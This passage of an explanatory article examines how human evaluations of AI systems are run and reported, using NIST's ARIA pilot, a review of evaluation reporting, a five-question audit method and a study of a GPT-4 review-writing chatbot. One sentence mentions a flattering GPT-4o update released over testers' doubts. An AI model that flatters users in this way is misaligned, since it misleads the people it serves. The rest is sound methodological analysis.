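| B, discussing a TV series without spoilers | 3.58 | 5.00 |
| C, planning a meal | 3.56 | 2.03 |

Application B's poor score from testers had little to do with spoilers. Its risk score was 0 for revealing spoilers, but 5.00 on three other questions, about whether the information was helpful, complete and satisfying. An application can avoid spoilers by saying very little, and the testers may have noticed that. NIST combines the two groups' scores into one figure, 4.29 for this application, which hides the difference between the groups.

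ARIA's design still leaves some decisions to developers. Participation is open to anyone but voluntary, so a developer with a risky product can stay away. Importing and freezing whole systems has become impractical, so NIST reaches each model over the internet and depends partly on the developer to keep the version unchanged. NIST plans to release anonymised conversations, but the example scores identify the applications only by letter. That protects participants and probably encourages them to take part, but it doesn't help anyone choose between products.

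International guidance is at an early stage. A network of government institutes from ten members, including the European Union, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States, completed its first best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document includes expert assessment and human uplift studies among its types of evaluation. Uplift studies measure whether an AI system helps people do a task better than they could with, for example, just an internet search. In November, NIST published a draft on these studies, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for super intelligence. NIST is accepting comments until February 22, 2027. These documents are guidance and don't legally require anyone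 to hire an outside evaluator.

### The case for testing in-house

Developers have good reasons to run their own human evaluations. Their staff can examine unreleased versions, read internal logs and ask engineers what changed. A team choosing between 20 variants in a week has no time to negotiate a contract for each test. Outside raters could also leak details of a product before its release, and some outputs may be too dangerous to show them. A company that wants to sell a good product also has an incentive to find its faults.

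A company can overrule its own testers, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o update, and the public may learn of the testers' doubts only afterwards. Access, speed and secrecy are reasons to test privately while building a model, but much weaker reasons to present the same results as public evidence that it is better than a rival's. A developer can use as many private tests as it likes to choose a version, then give that version to an outside evaluator for a final test with new requests and new raters. Lucky results in the private tests then don't inflate the final score, and the schedule grows by only one study.

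An evaluator can protect secrets without giving the developer a veto. The contract might delay publication until the model's release and give the developer two weeks to point out factual errors and confidential details. The evaluator would decide everything else. It can leave dangerous outputs out of the public data as long as it reports how many it withheld and why.

Outside evaluators aren't necessarily independent, because they may need a developer's permission to test its next model. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third-party evaluators, but that there are many questions about the field's independence. Public funding or a pool funded by several companies would make evaluators less dependent on any one client, though they would still need access to the models.

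A small developer that can't find or afford an outside evaluator can still register its plan, draw requests at random from a source it doesn't control, and publish the raw ratings and the number of variants it tried. Readers would have to trust the developer's count of variants, but they could check most of the rest.

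## Auditing a published evaluation

Readers can check only what researchers publish, which is often very little for human evaluations. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*. They started with 9,172 papers from the main language technology conferences of 2023 to 2025 and used language models to find 1,891 in which people judged long AI-generated texts. They then read 284 of these, all from 2024 and 2025, and checked whether each reported 20 facts that a reader would need to understand or repeat the evaluation.

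The median paper included seven of the 20 facts, and only five papers included more than 13. Some don't apply to every study, but Mei and colleagues think most studies should report about 15 or 16. They counted any mention of a fact, without judging whether it was detailed enough.

| Fact about the human evaluation | Share of papers that include it |
|---|---|
| Which qualities raters judged | 98% |
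| Number of outputs rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Raters' instructions | 52% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Where the researchers found the raters | 35% |
| A picture of the rating screen, or its code | 28% |
| A standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 9% |
| A power analysis to choose the sample size | 0% |

The most common number of raters was three, and the median number of outputs was 170. Since no paper used a power analysis, many researchers may have chosen these numbers out of habit. Readers can work out a rough margin of error. If a system wins 55% of 170 comparisons, the margin is about 7.5 percentage points either way, so the two systems could easily be equally good.

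Papers that used human labels to check an LLM judge were not noticeably better documented than the rest.

The review has weaknesses too. Its own authors did the coding, and on a test set of five papers, three of these coders matched the two lead authors' joint answers to yes/no questions 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. Individual percentages in the table could be off by several points, but errors of that size wouldn't raise a median of seven to 15. The review's sample paragraph, which shows how briefly researchers can report an evaluation, gives the agreement on yes/no questions as 73%.

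### What the datasheet leaves out

Researchers who want to report more can fill in the Human Evaluation Datasheet, an online form with about 60 questions. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) describes the current version. The questions cover the paper and its materials, the systems, the outputs and raters, each quality raters judged, and ethics. Many are multiple-choice, which makes studies easier to compare. Ideally, researchers complete the form before the study as part of a registered plan, then attach it to the paper. Other laboratories can use it to repeat the study, as those in the yearly reproduction tasks have done. Anyone who finds the form too long could start with *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), which lists 20 questions from an earlier version.

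Neither the datasheet nor Mei and colleagues' list covers anchoring and independence well.

| Fact | Mei and colleagues' 20 facts | Datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers selected the outputs | No | Yes |
| Whether the researchers rated outputs themselves | No, though the review recorded it separately | Yes |
| The exact question raters answered | Partly, under instructions | Yes |
| Whether raters had seen the model's answer or score | No | Only under a general question about what raters see |
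| Whether the study hid who or what wrote each text | No | Only under the same general question |
| The order in which raters saw the outputs | No | No |
| Who funded the study | No | No |
| Who could stop publication | No | No |

The datasheet's general question is about what raters can see while they judge. Its examples are the text, the rating scale, the instructions and the definitions, so a researcher could easily forget to mention a model's score in the corner of the screen. If raters saw the score on the previous screen, a researcher could leave it out and still answer truthfully. One more question would fix this: "Before judging an output, had raters seen any label, score or comment about it, and where did it come from?"

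Because of these gaps, counting how many of Mei and colleagues' 20 facts a paper reports is a poor way to judge how far to trust its results. Researchers could report all 20 and still have shown every rater the model's answers. A paper that reports only seven might be much better evidence if it also explains that the raters worked alone and didn't know which system had written each text.

### Five questions for an audit

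A reader can check most published evaluations with five questions, in this order:

1. Who judged? The raters may have used the system or only read its output. They may also be experts, employees of the developer or the paper's own authors. Authors served as raters in 13% of the papers in Mei and colleagues' sample that described their raters.
2. What had they seen? This includes the model's answer, other raters' scores and the name of the system, even if raters saw them before the rating task began.
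3. What were they asked? The exact wording matters, and so does whether every group of raters answered the same question.
4. How did the researchers choose the cases? A reader should look for who picked the requests and outputs, and whether the researchers dropped any outputs or raters after seeing the results.
5. Who controlled publication? The answer should cover who paid for the study, whether the researchers registered a plan, and whether anyone could have held back a bad result.

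Asking the questions in this order saves time because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary. For example, if raters saw the answers of the model they were helping to test, it hardly matters how carefully the researchers chose the cases.

Details missing from the main text may be in the appendix or in a picture of the rating screen. In a fifth of the papers Mei and colleagues read, the details of the human evaluation were only in the appendix. If they aren't in either place, the next step is to write to the authors.

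If it is still unclear whether raters saw the model's answers, a reader can calculate how much anchoring it would take to overturn the conclusion. Suppose a paper reports that an LLM judge agrees with people 90% of the time, and the reader needs a judge that agrees at least 80% of the time. Using the earlier formula, the true rate would fall below 80% if the adoption rate were higher than

(0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.5

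This conclusion would be fragile, because experiments with grammar and topic labels found adoption rates of about 0.3 to 0.5. It would be more secure for a reader who needed only 60% agreement, because the adoption rate would have to exceed 0.75 to overturn it.

### An example: product reviews written by AI

In *User Review Writing via Interview with Dialogue Systems*, Tanaka and Inaba (2024) tested a GPT-4 system that interviews people about a product and writes a review for them. They recruited 100 people on Mechanical Turk to use it, and each chose a product to discuss. The chatbot had instructions to ask at least eight questions. GPT-4 then turned the conversation into a review and used the review to predict a rating from one to five stars.

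The users saw the review and the predicted rating, then answered a survey. One question was, "If you were to rate this product again, what rating would you give it?" Tanaka and Inaba also recruited outside raters, who read the reviews and gave star ratings without seeing the predicted ratings.

The outside raters' ratings differed from the system's by an average of 0.12 stars, and the users' by 0.57. If no rating was more than one star away, 12 in 100 outside ratings differed from the system's, compared with 57 in 100 user ratings. Tanaka and Inaba concluded that the system "emphasizes objectivity over subjectivity in its ratings".

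The first three audit questions show that the two groups differed in three ways.

| | Users | Outside raters |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged? | People who knew the product | People who had only the review to go on |
| What had they seen? | The system's predicted rating | No prediction |
| What were they asked? | To rate the product | To give a rating for the review |

The outside raters did almost the same task as the system, since both read a text and gave it a star rating. Their close agreement suggests that GPT-4 and human readers interpret the tone of a review in much the same way, as Tanaka and Inaba reasonably conclude. But the agreement doesn't show that the predicted rating of the product is more objective than the user's own.

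Users could also draw on things the review left out. In one of the paper's examples, a man was satisfied with his electric shaver but mentioned that a small hair had once got stuck in it. The review included this, and the system predicted four stars. A reader would probably agree, but the owner might give five stars because the problem happened only once, or three because of something the chatbot never asked about. In the survey, 27% of users said they would have to rewrite more than half of the review before they were happy to post it, so the text probably missed much of what some of them thought.

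Another figure in the paper makes objectivity a less likely explanation. Tanaka and Inaba had outside raters read 100 reviews written by Amazon customers, and the raters' scores differed from the customers' own by an average of 0.59 stars. No AI had written or rated these reviews, yet the gap was almost the same as the 0.57 between the system and its users. A gap of that size may be normal when one person knows the product and the other has only read a review. The comparison is rough because the products and writers were different.

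Tanaka and Inaba don't report the average difference between users' and outside raters' ratings, but if both figures cover the same reviews, it must be between 0.57 − 0.12 = 0.45 and 0.57 + 0.12 = 0.69 stars. They also don't report whether users tended to give higher or lower ratings than the system. The direction matters because a developer can easily correct a system that is consistently half a star too generous, whereas errors in both directions probably mean that the system misinterpreted some users.

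The fourth audit question matters for a different result. Outside raters found the system's review more helpful in 56% of pairs and the Amazon review more helpful in 38%. The researchers took the Amazon reviews from the 5% with the most helpfulness votes, which made the comparison demanding. But they matched each pair by category, star rating and the closest product name, so the two reviews could be about different products. Some of the raters' choices may therefore reflect which product was easier to write about.

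Tanaka and Inaba tested their own system and don't mention a registered plan. They are university researchers and may have had no commercial interest in the result, but like most researchers they presumably hoped their system would do well.

### Why the users' gap may be too small

Suppose a user would have given a product three stars but settles on four after seeing that the system predicted five. The difference between the user and the system shrinks from two stars to one. If Tanaka and Inaba's users anchored on the prediction in this way, the 0.57 is lower than the gap would be for users who hadn't seen the system's prediction.

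People's ratings of things they have just experienced move towards a prediction they have been shown. In 2011, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, had about 200 people watch the same episode of a television comedy and rate it from one to five stars. Some first saw a made-up prediction of how much they would like it.

| What viewers saw | Average rating after a prediction of 1.5 | Average rating after a prediction of 4.5 |
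|---|---|---|
| A prediction before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| A prediction after the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| A prediction before the episode, from a system described as being in early development | 2.83 | 3.08 |

Viewers who saw no prediction gave the episode an average of 3.22. The second row is closest to Tanaka and Inaba's study, because those viewers watched the episode before they saw the prediction. The prediction still affected their ratings about as much as it did for people who saw the prediction before watching. The difference in the third row could be due to chance, so people may resist a prediction they have reason to doubt. Tanaka and Inaba's users had just watched the system write a review that most of them considered faithful to what they had said, so they probably had little reason to distrust its rating.

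Adomavicius and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people rated films they had already rated. They mostly repeated their old ratings when they saw no prediction, but tended to give higher or lower ratings when they saw a prediction that the researchers had raised or lowered by a point.

Another experiment by Adomavicius and colleagues suggests how large the effect could be. They took real predictions of how much 61 people would like various jokes, shifted some of them by up to 1.5 stars, and then showed people the predictions. On average, ratings moved by 0.35 stars for every star of shift. The journal version, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), describes the effect as continuous and linear.

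If Tanaka and Inaba's users moved 35% of the way from their own opinion to the system's prediction, the 0.57 stars is the 65% that remained. The original gap would have been

0.57 / (1 − 0.35) = 0.88 stars

This is only an illustration, since people may be less sure of their opinion of a joke than of a product they own. If users moved 10% of the way toward the prediction, the gap would have been 0.63 stars, and if they moved half the way, it would have been 1.14. Some users may have resented the prediction and moved away from it, in which case the 0.57 could be too high.

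A larger gap would strengthen the finding that outside raters were closer to the system than users were. But it would weaken Tanaka and Inaba's other conclusion, that the system's reviews accurately capture what reviewers feel. A gap of 0.57 stars between the system and its users is about the same as the gap between ordinary readers and Amazon reviewers, while a gap of 0.88 would be clearly larger.

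### Redesigning the study

A better study would separate the three differences between the groups by using four groups and asking them all the same question. Some raters would be users and others outsiders, and half of the users and half of the outsiders, chosen at random, would see the system's prediction. Everyone would read the review and answer, "Going only by this review, how many stars would you give the product?"

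The researchers would interview users and generate the reviews as before, but show the predicted rating to only half of the users. Each review would go to several outsiders who had never owned the product, half of whom would see the prediction. No outsider should judge the same review twice, and assigning each outsider to only one condition would be safest. The researchers can't randomly decide who owns a shaver, so they should recruit the outsiders from the same pool as the users. For the same reason, comparing people who saw the prediction with people who didn't would be more reliable than comparing users with outsiders.

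The table shows four possible results, with invented figures for the average difference from the system's prediction in stars.

| Users, prediction hidden | Users, prediction seen | Outsiders, prediction hidden | Outsiders, prediction seen | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.12 | Nobody anchors. Users interpret the review differently because they know the product. |
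| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.08 | Both groups anchor. Users also interpret the review differently, and seeing the prediction hides part of that difference. |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | Both groups interpret the review the same way. The original gap arose mainly because users rated the product and outsiders rated from the text. |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.12 | Users react against the prediction, so the original study may have made the gap look too large. |

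In the second row, seeing the prediction shrinks both groups' gaps by a third, so users are no more easily influenced than outsiders, even though the users' gap falls by 0.30 stars and the outsiders' by only 0.04. As with the adoption rate, the right comparison is between the shares of the gap that disappear.

Asking every group the same question makes the groups comparable, but that question doesn't cover what a shopper most wants to know, the owner's opinion of the product. Users should also rate the product itself. Answers from users who hadn't seen the prediction would provide an unanchored figure to replace the 0.57. Some users might repeat the number they had just given for the review, so half of them should answer the product question first.

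This wouldn't need a much larger study. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.7 stars, about 85 users in each half would give the usual 80% power to detect a change from 0.90 to 0.60. Tanaka and Inaba recruited 100 users for their main system and another 100 for a simpler version, so adding a second group of 100 who didn't see the prediction would have been manageable. Displaying the prediction less prominently wouldn't be an adequate substitute. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019) reports tests of several ways to display predicted ratings, none of which removed the bias completely.

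The researchers could also raise or lower some of the predictions by one star at random, as Adomavicius and colleagues did with the jokes. A real prediction might change a user's rating for a good reason, for example by making the user reconsider what the review says. A random shift provides no such reason, so ratings that follow it are clearer evidence of anchoring. The researchers would need to explain the changes to participants afterwards.

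None of these results would show whether the system is objective, because the study has no independent measure of how good the products are. The researchers could get one by averaging ratings from many other owners of the same product, then check whether that average is closer to the system's prediction or to the individual user's rating. If it is consistently closer to the prediction, Tanaka and Inaba would have better grounds for their claim. Until then, it would be more accurate to call the predicted ratings consistent with the reviews. That consistency is still useful, because a shopper who sees four stars above a review expects the text to match.
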